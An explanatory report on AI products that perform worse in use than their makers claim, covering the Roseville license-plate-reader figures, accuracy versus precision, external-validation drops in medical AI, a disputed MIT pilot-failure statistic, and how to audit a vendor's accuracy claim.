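# Deployed AI systems that do not perform as claimed: the evidence, how claims are audited, and the effect on trust

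## What a performance claim says and how it is measured

A performance claim is a statement by a system's maker or operator about how well it does a task, such as "98% accurate". Companies make such claims for AI software that reads medical scans, matches faces, answers customers' questions or removes posts from social networks. Hospitals, police forces and private buyers often choose products based on these claims, and few can check them before paying. When researchers, auditors or users have later measured a system at work, they have often found it doing worse than the claim led people to expect, though some claims have held up. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "accurate" for several different quantities.

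### The Roseville plate readers

An automated license plate reader is a roadside camera with software that turns the picture of a plate into text. The software checks the text against a "hot list" of plates that police connect with stolen cars or serious crimes, and sends an alert when it finds a match. Roseville, California, gets its readers from Flock Safety, the leading supplier in the United States. The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that the software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71%, and that the other 416 were correct. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that Flock has at various times claimed accuracy between 93% and 99%.

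The case became widely known through Business Insider, which reported in July 2026 on hundreds of pages of the department's records. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) quotes that report at length, including that Flock sent the alerts in 2023 and 2024. The department's own statement gives the counts without years. Most other coverage retells the same report, so the number of articles adds little evidence, and some details have changed in the retelling. For example, TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) says the software misread one driver's plate at least six times, taking a 9 for an 8, whereas Jalopnik says it took an 8 for a 9. The 71% figure is more reliable because the department publishes it about a system that it still uses and defends.

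Flock called the figure a "mischaracterization" in a statement to the technology site Gizmodo (Dellinger, 2026, *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time*). The company said the 71% covers only the cases in which the system flagged a plate. It added that Roseville had older hardware and had wanted its cameras higher up and further from traffic than Flock usually recommends. The city had also asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of cars, to avoid recording faces. Flock said performance in Roseville has since improved significantly, but the police dispute this.

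Unusual placement is a plausible cause of bad reads, but if old cameras in poor positions were the cause, Flock had the time and means to replace or move them. Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, as Jalopnik points out, and the department had complained to the company dozens of times over four years. Carscoops' *This California City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* is right that one city's trouble does not make every Flock camera unreliable.

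The city gave its residents a different answer, accepting the 71% but saying that it applies only to automated alerts, not to the searches officers run by hand, which are the more common use of the system. It also said that no misread had led to a stop or an arrest. Before a stop, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list and asks the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted. An officer must then find the car, look at the physical plate and read the number back to the dispatcher. California law does not require this check, so the protection in Roseville comes from the department's own rules and is not evidence that the cameras are accurate.

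### The parts of a claim

The two sides in Roseville were talking about different numbers. To compare two performance figures, a reader needs to know the task, population, metric, threshold, ground truth and comparator for each.

The task is what the system is supposed to do. Reading a plate and picking out a wanted car are different tasks, even though the same camera does both. Flock's percentages are for reading plates, but police officers act on alerts about wanted cars.

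The population is the set of cases over which someone computed the figure. Flock told Gizmodo that it measures performance under "optimal deployment conditions", where its cameras capture more than 99% of vehicles in clear weather and rain. The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed for two residents who are suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its 176 Flock cameras, gives lower figures. According to the filing, the cameras capture 97% of passing cars and read 93% of plates accurately, and more than 90% at night. The plaintiffs had a reason to present the cameras as effective, because they argue that the network tracks people too well.

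It is also unclear which plates the 93% covers. If it means 93% of the plates that the cameras capture, then the share of all passing cars whose plates are correctly recorded in the database is 0.97 × 0.93, or about 90%. The Institute for Justice's later article, *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), describes Flock's claim as 93 of every 100 plates that pass. A few percentage points matter at Flock's volume. Its marketing claims more than 20 billion reads a month, and at a 7% error rate, 1.4 billion of 20 billion reads would be wrong.

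The metric is the quantity that the percentage expresses. The phrase "a high rate of accuracy" in Flock Safety's published policy includes no number or metric, so nobody could test it.

According to the same policy, the cameras do not send low-confidence plate reads to the user. Most recognition software scores each output for how likely it is to be right, and the operator sets a threshold score below which the system withholds the output. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but more missed cars. It can also raise the accuracy figure without improving the camera. Suppose a camera reads 1,000 plates and gets 930 right. A filter then discards 50 of the wrong reads and 30 of the right ones. Of the 920 reads that reach the police, 900 are correct, so accuracy rises from 93% to 98%, even though the police receive 30 fewer correct reads.

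Ground truth is the answer that the tester treats as correct when scoring the system. In Roseville, people established it by comparing photographs with the listed plates. Flock's website uses a much weaker standard for another claim. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* reports that, according to the website, only nine of every million alerts the company sends to police are flagged as inaccurate. The magazine could not verify this. Even if the figure is accurate, it counts only complaints, so any alert that an officer ignored, forgot or never checked counts as correct. The Roseville department checked 1,427 alerts and found errors at a rate equivalent to about 708,000 per million.

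A tester also has to decide what counts as an error. A plate reader can read a plate correctly and still produce a wrong alert if the plate should have been removed from the hot list weeks earlier. A test that scores only character reading would pass such alerts. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that litigates against these cameras, reviewed news reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which police wrongly stopped or detained someone after a plate-reader alert. It says this is probably an undercount. Machine errors explained about a third of the cases. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed. An audit in Los Angeles also counted stops of innocent drivers, and TechSpot names outdated or inaccurate records as a primary cause.

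The last part is the comparator, the other system or human practice against which a buyer should judge the result. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* (2026) sensibly advises customers choosing a plate reader to mount two vendors' cameras close together, facing the same lanes, and to compare them by day, by night and in rain or fog, at different vehicle speeds and on different types of plate. To limit bias, it suggests using testers who are new to both systems. Its criteria include capture rate and read accuracy, but not the share of alerts that turn out to be right, which was Roseville's concern.

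### Four outcomes and five metrics

A system that sorts cases into two groups can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. For a license plate reader, a positive case is a car whose plate is on the hot list.

| | Plate is on the hot list | Plate is not on the hot list |
|---|---|---|
| System sends an alert | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| System sends no alert | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

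All the common metrics are ratios of these four counts, but their values can be far apart. As an illustration, suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 plates, of which 100 are wanted, and read 93% of all plates correctly. They raise 93 true alerts and miss 7 wanted cars. They also misread 7% of the other 999,900 plates, or about 70,000. Nearly all of these misreads are harmless because the garbled text matches nothing on the hot list. If one misread in 300 happens to match a wanted plate, the cameras raise about 233 false alerts. The police then receive 326 alerts, of which 71% are false.

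| Metric | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all cases that the system gets right | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 99.98% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are truly positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 29% |
| Recall | share of truly positive cases that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 93% |
| False positive rate | share of truly negative cases that the system wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.023% |
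| Prevalence | share of all cases that are truly positive | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.01% |

In medicine, precision goes by the name of positive predictive value and recall by that of sensitivity.

A salesman could truthfully describe these cameras as 99.98% accurate, and a critic could just as truthfully call them wrong 71% of the time. The accuracy figure is the less useful of the two, because true negatives swamp everything else in it. A camera that never sent an alert would miss all 100 wanted cars and still score 99.99%, which is better than the working system. For rare events, accuracy in this sense is close to worthless as a guide to how well a system detects them. (The 93% in the example is a different quantity again, the share of plates that the software transcribes correctly, although vendors call that "accuracy" too.)

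The one-in-300 figure is an assumption chosen to reproduce Roseville's 71%, so the match is not evidence about Roseville. In practice, the figure would depend on the length of the hot list and on how often the software's typical errors turn one valid plate number into another. Outdated entries on the list would add false alerts but no true ones. The arithmetic does show that cameras can have a read accuracy of 93% even when 71% of their alerts are false.

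The reason is prevalence. Write *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When wanted cars are very rare, 1 − *p* is almost 1, and more than half of all alerts are false as soon as *f* exceeds *rp*. In the example *rp* is 0.000093 and *f* is 0.000233. A false positive rate of about one in 4,300 sounds excellent, but it is two and a half times too high to keep up with so few wanted cars. Changing only the number of wanted cars, with the same cameras and the same one-in-300 assumption, moves precision across almost its whole range:

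| Wanted plates per million | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 233 | 4% |
| 100 | 93 | 233 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 233 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 9,300 | 231 | 98% |

A vendor that tested its system on a set of plates in which one in a hundred was wanted could honestly report a precision of 98%. A police department using the same system where only one plate in ten thousand is wanted would find that most of its alerts were false. More accurate reading would help, but because wanted plates are so rare, a quarter of the alerts would still be false even if read accuracy rose from 93% to 99%.

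Roseville's count fills only the top row of the two-by-two table, so it gives only precision, 416 out of 1,427. Calculating recall would also require the number of wanted cars that passed the cameras without triggering an alert, which the alert log doesn't record. In emails, the department complained of such misses, and Techdirt mentions at least two cases in which the system failed to record the vehicles of criminal suspects. Checks on deployed systems often have this gap, because staff receive false alarms and can count them, but learn of misses only from another source.

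### Characters and plates

Flock more recently told Gizmodo that it measures more than 96% "OCR accuracy", referring to optical character recognition, the step that turns the image into text. Business Insider's report, as quoted by Techdirt, says that in optimal conditions the cameras accurately read more than 96% of license plate characters. The 93% in the Norfolk filing is a share of whole plates, so the two figures do not show that the cameras improved.

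A standard California plate has seven characters, and one wrong character makes the whole reading wrong. If a system reads each character correctly 96% of the time and errors are independent, it would read all seven correctly about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). In the earlier illustration, lowering the read accuracy from 93% to 75% would raise the share of alerts that are false from 71% to about 92%.

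Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because blur, dirt or a plate frame can spoil several characters at once. This clustering leaves more plates fully correct. A thousand plates carry 7,000 characters, and at 96% accuracy 280 of those are wrong. If every error falls on a different plate, 72% of plates are right. If each affected plate has all seven characters wrong, only 40 plates are affected and 96% are right. A character accuracy of exactly 96% could therefore mean anything from 72% to 96% per plate. To reach the 93% in the Norfolk filing, the 280 errors would have to fall on just 70 plates, an average of four each. That seems high, given that many of the misreads on the Institute for Justice's list involve a single character, such as a 7 read as a 2. Flock does say "more than" 96%, so the actual figure may be higher, and with independent errors a character accuracy of 99% would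 give 93% per plate. The two figures may also come from different tests. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so a buyer who wants to know the per-plate accuracy would have to ask for it.

### Three kinds of gap

When a system's results in use look worse than its maker's claim, the gap can have three quite different causes.

The claim may be false, which someone could show by repeating the maker's test under the conditions the maker named and getting a lower number. Nothing published about Roseville amounts to such a test. The police scored alerts from cameras in positions that Flock does not recommend, so their count cannot refute Flock's claim about how well its cameras read characters in optimal conditions.

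A claim may also be true but concern the wrong quantity. A police department can learn little from character accuracy or plate accuracy about how many alerts it can believe, and even less from complaints per million alerts. Flock raises a similar problem when it objects to a "mischaracterization" by critics, who it says mistook a figure about alerts for a figure about all reads. That objection is fair, but a customer could equally object to being given a figure about reads, since officers respond to alerts.

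A claim can also be about the right quantity and true in the maker's test, yet fail in use because the customer's cameras, plates or weather differ from those in the test. Researchers call this distribution shift. Flock gave this kind of explanation when it cited old hardware and high, distant cameras.

Flock has offered both of the last two explanations. If Roseville's trouble comes mainly from the rarity of wanted cars, well-placed modern cameras will also send mostly false alerts wherever wanted cars are as rare and hot lists are as long. If it comes mainly from the installation, Roseville is an exception. There is little evidence from elsewhere, and the Institute for Justice found only one jurisdiction, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly publishes reports of such errors. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in at least a third of the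 traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. That suggests bad alerts also occur outside Roseville, but "data problems" can include stale hot lists as well as misreads, and the stops cover only the alerts that officers chose to act on.

Roseville's published figures do not include the number of plates that its cameras read or the share that they read correctly, but that share would be easy to check. Comparing a random sample of about 600 reads with the photographs would give it to within two percentage points. A result near 93% would mean that the cameras were reading about as well as the Norfolk filing describes and that the false alerts came from the scarcity of wanted cars. A much lower result would point to the installation. A second camera in a standard position over the same lanes, which Flock's own guide recommends for comparing vendors, would then show how much of the shortfall was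 due to the placement.

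## Why systems do worse in use than in their makers' tests

A system can fall short of its maker's figures for many reasons besides badly placed cameras. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) sorted these reasons with the help of a database of AI controversies compiled by journalists. From more than 800 cases, they kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself.

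### A question that policy skips

Raji and colleagues' main complaint is that lawmakers, ethicists and even many critics of AI assume that a product works, and argue about whether it is fair, explainable or open to misuse. Audits of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether the software selects people from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others, and rarely check whether its scores predict who would do the job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would pass such an audit. Raji and colleagues want people to ask first whether a product works, because a product without benefits has nothing to weigh against its harms. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software, which strongly emphasize performance.

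Their taxonomy has four main classes of failure:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No available data could support the prediction | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced software in 2020 that would infer "criminality" from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or leave out safety features | Idaho based a formula for disability assistance on historical records after discarding two-thirds of them as faulty |
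| Deployment failures | The system meets conditions, attackers or uses that its developers did not plan for | Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do |
| Communication failures | The seller overstates what the system can do, or sells it for the wrong purpose | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that accountants in Texas and the Philippines mostly did by hand |

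A product can belong to more than one class. IBM sold its Watson system to cancer hospitals although American patient records were too fragmented for the task, and it also promised too much in its marketing. The cases all predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about current chatbots, but the classes still apply to chatbots.

Overselling explains some of the gap between claims and results. But even a careful and honest maker can publish a score that its system never matches in customers' use, and this can happen in several common ways.

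### Unfamiliar data and leaked answers

Developers usually split the data they have collected, then train the system on one part and test it on the other. For a medical system, both parts come from the same hospitals, scanners and patients, so the test misses distribution shift, meaning differences between the developer's data and a customer's. These differences usually lower the system's score on the customer's data. Workado had this problem when it sold the general public a detector for AI-written text that it had built for academic writing.

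In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) measured this drop in performance for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. The team trained the model on American records, and it scored 0.84 on the portion they had set aside for testing. It scored 0.67 on 40,132 admissions to intensive care units in Berlin, only half as far above guessing.

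Patients and treatments differ between the two countries. The model also used which measurements were missing as an input, and this partly depends on each hospital's habits in ordering tests. Some of the drop may have nothing to do with the model. The Berlin records contained no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotic treatment. This means that the ground truth changed as well as the patients.

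Data leakage inflates the test score. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 scans, and 300 of them come from patients whose other scans were in the training data. The software gets 98% of those 300 right and 80% of the other 700. It does better on the 300 because it has picked up features of the individual patients. Its test score is (294 + 560) / 1,000, or about 85%. A hospital that buys the software has only new patients, so it gets 80%. Leakage can also occur when an input reveals the answer, as when software for detecting pneumonia receives a list of the patient's current antibiotics.

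Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews that had found such errors and counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The 2023 journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, lowered the count to 294. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* gives the latest count, from May 2024, as 648 papers in 30 fields.

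The total shows that leakage is widespread but not how common it is, because the list covers only fields where somebody has looked for it. The share of affected papers varies greatly, from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction. Counting the affected papers also involves judgment. For one review of 62 radiology papers, the 2022 table lists all 62 as affected and the current list only 16.

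Kapoor and Narayanan also examined how leakage affected findings in civil war prediction. Four papers had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four contained leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage over logistic regression.

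Nobody could have found these errors without access to the code and data, which buyers of commercial software seldom have. The survey covers only academic research, so how often leakage inflates vendors' figures is unknown.

### Labels, thresholds and easy cases

A score also depends on where the right answers come from. Developers often cannot observe the thing they care about, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of deep learning in radiology. The ground truth was the radiology report in 66% of them and a pathology report, which researchers generally regard as the gold standard, in only 9%. If software is both trained and tested on radiologists' reports, repeating the radiologists' mistakes counts as correct, which inflates its score relative to its accuracy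 at detecting disease. The test can also lower the score unfairly, because finding a tumor the radiologist missed counts as an error.

Predictive policing has a more serious version of this problem. Recorded crime depends partly on which victims report it and where officers patrol, so software can score well by predicting where police will patrol. Raji and colleagues classify predictive policing as practically impossible because accurate data on when and where crimes occur does not exist.

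Makers also choose which metric to publish. On the same Berlin patients, the sepsis model scored 0.67 when Do and colleagues assessed its predictions continuously through the stay, and 0.61 when they assessed one prediction at a fixed time before onset. A third common method, which takes each patient's highest score, can mislead when patients with and without sepsis stay for different lengths of time, because a longer stay gives more opportunities for a high score by luck. A developer who tried all three methods could publish whichever result looked best. Reporting is also uneven. Of 23 studies in *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (2026), 19 gave the area under the curve but only 14 gave specificity, the share of negative cases that the model gets right.

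A system can also do worse in use if customers set a different threshold from the one behind the maker's figure. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software, at its default setting. The software falsely matched 28 of them to people in a database of mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99% confidence. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon's promotion had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it did not know it needed to change the default.

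Easy test cases raise the score too. If software detects 98% of obvious tumors and 60% of subtle ones, it will find 94% of all tumors in a test set where 90% are obvious, but only 79% in a clinic where half are subtle. Similarly, Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its Chinese-to-English translation was as accurate as a human's, but other researchers found that the software fell short when they judged whole documents or compared it with expert translators.

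External validation data can also be easy, and a good score on easy data gives little reassurance that a system will do well in use. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson describes one such dataset, a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained "very straightforward examples".

### After the launch

A performance figure that was right at launch can go out of date. Hospitals change their treatments and buy new scanners, and fraudsters learn what a system catches. A system that nobody updates should therefore score lower over time, although an update from the vendor can raise its scores again.

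Evidence for this decay is thinner than for the other mechanisms. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, come closest to measuring it. They graded how closely the patients in each later test resembled those used to build the model, with the period of treatment as one of five criteria. Models lost about 4% of their margin over guessing on patients who closely resembled the original ones and 17% on patients who resembled them less. Because the grades also reflect the type of clinic, the treatment and other differences, the results don't show how much of the loss came from the passage of time.

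The people who use a system also affect its results, but most makers' tests leave them out. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, according to records that Raji and colleagues cite. Those searches would be less accurate than the ones in any test that used clear portraits.

People can also act too readily on what a system produces. In Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent someone else to sit an English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began to cancel visas even though it had no expertise to check the results. Experts later disagreed about the method's error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. Users can also lower the final error rate, as the dispatchers in Roseville do when they check a plate before a stop.

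### How large the drop usually is

Only systematic reviews, not individual cases, can show how often these things happen. External validation is the most useful test for this purpose, and medicine has far more of it than other fields. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal with external scores for radiology software. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the study's main figures, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* reports that it classed a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 as substantial. Kelly and colleagues made a similar comparison, and Wessler and colleagues did so for models that predict heart disease and its outcomes.

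| Review | What it compared | Share that did worse externally | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 86 radiology algorithms | over 80% | more than 0.10 for 24% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 77 radiology studies, 2015–2019 | not given | 6% on average; 10% or less for 78% |
| Wessler and colleagues | about 1,700 tests of heart models from 1990–2015 | 81% | median of 11% of the margin over guessing |

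The two radiology reviews roughly agree that most algorithms perform slightly worse on outside data, and that between a fifth and a quarter perform much worse. In Kelly and colleagues' review, the changes ranged from a 44% drop to a 4% improvement.

Wessler and colleagues mostly studied conventional statistical models, so the problem predates modern AI and isn't limited to it. The median AUROC in their review fell from 0.77 to 0.73 on external validation, but results varied widely, even for the same model. One widely used score for the risk of heart surgery had 94 external validations, with AUROCs from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90. A hospital therefore can't predict from one good external result how a model will perform on its own patients.

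Newer reviews of single diseases show more mixed results. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) describes several models that kept their accuracy on data from elsewhere. One for brain scans went from 96.4% to 98.2%, but a speech model fell from 0.98 to 0.78. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), which covers a cancer of the eye, found that external results generally equalled or exceeded internal ones, though only three studies reported external results.

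*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) shows why averages can be too reassuring. Average recall was 0.90 in studies with independent external validation and 0.92 in those with internal validation only. But the reviewers would expect recall in a new externally validated study to fall anywhere from 0.32 to 0.99.

Who does the testing also matters. Wessler and colleagues found that the loss was about 10 percentage points smaller when the developers reported the external test in the same article as the model. A model for predicting bleeding during surgery scored 0.85 internally, 0.80 in its developers' external test, and 0.63 when another team tested it in several countries. Such independent checks can be very rare. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* (2024) found none for the 486 models it covered. In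 *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of software for detecting an eye disease, studies with a vendor's involvement reported higher recall and specificity than the rest, but the differences were not statistically significant.

These reviews measure whether a published model's score falls on data from elsewhere, not whether products in daily use match their sales claims. Of the 535 studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, 98% were retrospective and only one was a prospective evaluation in real clinical work. The reviews therefore miss much of the effect of users, thresholds and decay, and the gap for a working product could be larger.

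They also cover only models that somebody validated and published, and 58% of the heart models had no external validation at all. Kelly and colleagues suspected that journals favored good results, because nearly all the published scores were high. If so, the average drop of 6% is probably an underestimate. There is much less evidence of this kind outside medicine, and the medical percentages should not be applied to plate readers or chatbots.

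### The case against lists of failures

Defenders of AI products can reasonably object that the well-known failures are a selected sample. Raji and colleagues chose their 283 cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show what share of deployed systems fail. Journalists and auditors have little reason to investigate a system that works without problems. The vendor may also have replaced the version that failed by the time test results come out. Flock made roughly this point when it said that its Roseville cameras had since improved.

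Many reports of failure also leave out how often people make mistakes at the same task. A review of deep learning in medical imaging found that internal validation overstates the accuracy of both health professionals and algorithms, Radiology Business reported. In the studies with the most transparent reporting and tests on outside data, the software performed as well as the professionals, according to Health Imaging. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, 26 radiologists who had recently passed that exam took ten mock versions and passed only four on average. The cases were probably harder than those in the real exam, but a product that made as many errors would look bad in a report that left out the radiologists' results.

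A system can also perform worse than advertised and still improve on what a hospital used before. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) compared AI with conventional severity scores for sepsis patients in intensive care. AI usually did better, by a median of 0.108 in AUROC, although only 27 of the 75 studies had external validation.

The objection is right that a list of scandals does not prove that most AI fails. But such a list leaves out hidden failures as well as successes. Idaho treated its benefits formula as a trade secret, and the formula's flaws came to light only after a class action and a court order. People who lose a benefit or a job offer because of a faulty score may never learn that software was involved. The list is still good evidence of how systems fail, and Raji and colleagues used it mostly for that purpose.

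### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Some failure statistics have spread much further than their evidence justifies. In August 2025, the Fortune article *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) stated that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by NANDA, an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. News outlets repeated the figure widely, and it contributed to a fall in technology shares.

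The report gives the share of organizations that reached each stage with two kinds of tool:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The 95% is every organization that did not successfully implement a custom tool, and most of them had never tried one. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) pointed out that 20% of organizations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, which is a success rate of one in four. The same calculation gives four in five for general chatbots. Journalists took the error from the report, which itself describes the 95% as a failure rate. It also says that 95% of organizations get "zero return", which is hard to reconcile with the 40% that had successfully implemented chatbots.

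The standard for success was also high and rather vague. Users or executives had to have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that broke even or brought modest benefits counted as a failure, as BigDATAwire also pointed out. Challapally and colleagues call the figures only "directionally accurate". They say the figures rest on individual interviews and that organizations may define success differently.

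The report draws on interviews with only 52 organizations, 153 survey responses and a review of over 300 public AI projects. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) gives 150 interviews and 350 survey responses, two to three times as many. If the 5% refers to the 52 organizations, as Wiblin thinks, it represents about three companies, and sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's figure of one in four is no more certain, since it would mean about three successes in ten pilots, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 7% and 65%.

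Wiblin also objects that everyone who wrote the report works on the kind of AI agent technology it recommends as the remedy. Fortune saw no indication that NANDA had skewed the results, and thought they were similar to those of earlier surveys. But the surveys Fortune cites measured other things. Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots did not reach production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots.

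The main problem with using the report to judge performance claims is that it never compares what a tool did with what its vendor had promised. Respondents most often named unwillingness to adopt new tools as an obstacle, followed by concerns about output quality. A pilot can therefore fail even if the software performs exactly as its maker said.

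## How an outsider tests a vendor's claim

Checking a vendor's claim requires an audit, which is a planned comparison of how a system behaves with how the vendor says it behaves. Suppose a vendor sells retailers software that picks out complaints from customers' emails, and advertises it as "98% accurate". A retailer, journalist or regulator can test that figure with a few hundred emails and no access to the vendor's code.

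### Turning the claim into a test

The auditor begins by rewriting the claim so that a test could show it is false. For example, the claim that software identifies complaint emails with "98% accuracy" is too vague because it doesn't specify whose emails, which settings or what counts as a complaint. A testable version would be: "On English-language emails that retailers received last month, the software at its default settings agrees with trained complaints staff at least 98% of the time." Before the test, it is sensible to show the vendor this wording and decide which result would count against the claim.

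If two sides don't first agree on the criterion for testing a claim, they can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica and the tool's developer disagreed about whether it was fair, and each side's finding was correct by its own criterion. ProPublica found that the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every group.

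The auditor next defines the population, here all the emails that reached the retailer in a given month, and draws a random sample from the complete log rather than from the mistakes that staff happen to remember. The emails should also be newer than the software, so that the vendor cannot have trained on them. The auditor learns less from 300 emails sent by 30 customers than from 300 sent by separate customers, because one person's emails tend to be alike.

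Real cases are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems, so auditors often use ready-made or invented ones. Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, object that such tests can miss how a system behaves in use. They want auditors to produce inputs the way users do and to judge outputs by what people do with them, which means observing and interviewing users as well as scoring answers. One study they cite found that language models' benchmark scores depend on the user's earlier chat history. Another found that judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending, in which case its error rate is a poor measure of its effect on defendants. However, a contextual audit covers only one use of a system, so a vendor with customers in ten industries would need ten audits.

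The auditor should also run the whole product as a customer would, and record the version and date. The email software might lose attachments before its model reads them, and a test of the model alone would not reveal that. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) points out that aircraft certification requires system-level tests for system-level faults. In AI, by contrast, over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system, according to a finding the paper cites. The paper identifies 58 documents on audits of how a system's parts work together, but nearly two-thirds of them proposed a method without applying an existing one.

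If possible, the vendor should not be able to tell test cases from ordinary ones. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

### Fixing the right answers

At least two people should label each email independently, without seeing the software's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. Labelers who see the software's answer may accept it even when it is wrong. If they accepted half the errors of a system that is 92% accurate, its measured accuracy would rise to 96%.

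Careless labeling usually makes software look less accurate than it is. Suppose the software is right on 98% of emails, and a single labeler is wrong on 3% of them, at random. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03, or about 95%. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that a vendor claiming 98% had exaggerated. With three such labelers and a majority vote, the labels are wrong only about 0.3% of the time, and measured accuracy rises to 97.7%. This works only if the labelers make mistakes on different emails, because a vote can't correct a sarcastic email that all three misread.

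Sometimes an auditor has no agreed right answer to check a system against. Harvey and colleagues studied motion capture, in which software infers the position of a person's skeleton from sensors. An auditor checking the software's figure for the length of a forearm might want the length of one of the two bones, but nobody can measure those directly in a living person. A tape measure gives the distance between points on the skin, which changes with the arm's position. They suggest borrowing the principle of symmetry from the sociology of science. The auditor treats each measurement as provisionally true, works out what would follow, and investigates the assumptions behind any conflict.

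Symmetry keeps an auditor from faulting a system for disagreeing with a flawed standard. It does not produce a single accuracy figure, but it can still settle some claims. If the email software falls well short of 98% under both a strict and a loose definition of a complaint, the vendor cannot blame the shortfall on the definition.

### Twenty-four errors in 300 emails

Say the auditor tests 300 fresh emails and finds 24 errors. The software got 276 right, or 92%. A different random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor needs an interval that allows for chance. For a share *p̂* measured on *n* cases, the 95% Wilson interval is

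( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

Here *p̂* is 0.92 and *n* is 300, which gives (0.9264 ± 0.0314) / 1.0128, or about 88% to 95%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. The claimed 98% is well above this interval. If the software were 98% accurate, the auditor would expect 6 errors, and the chance of finding 24 or more would be below one in ten million.

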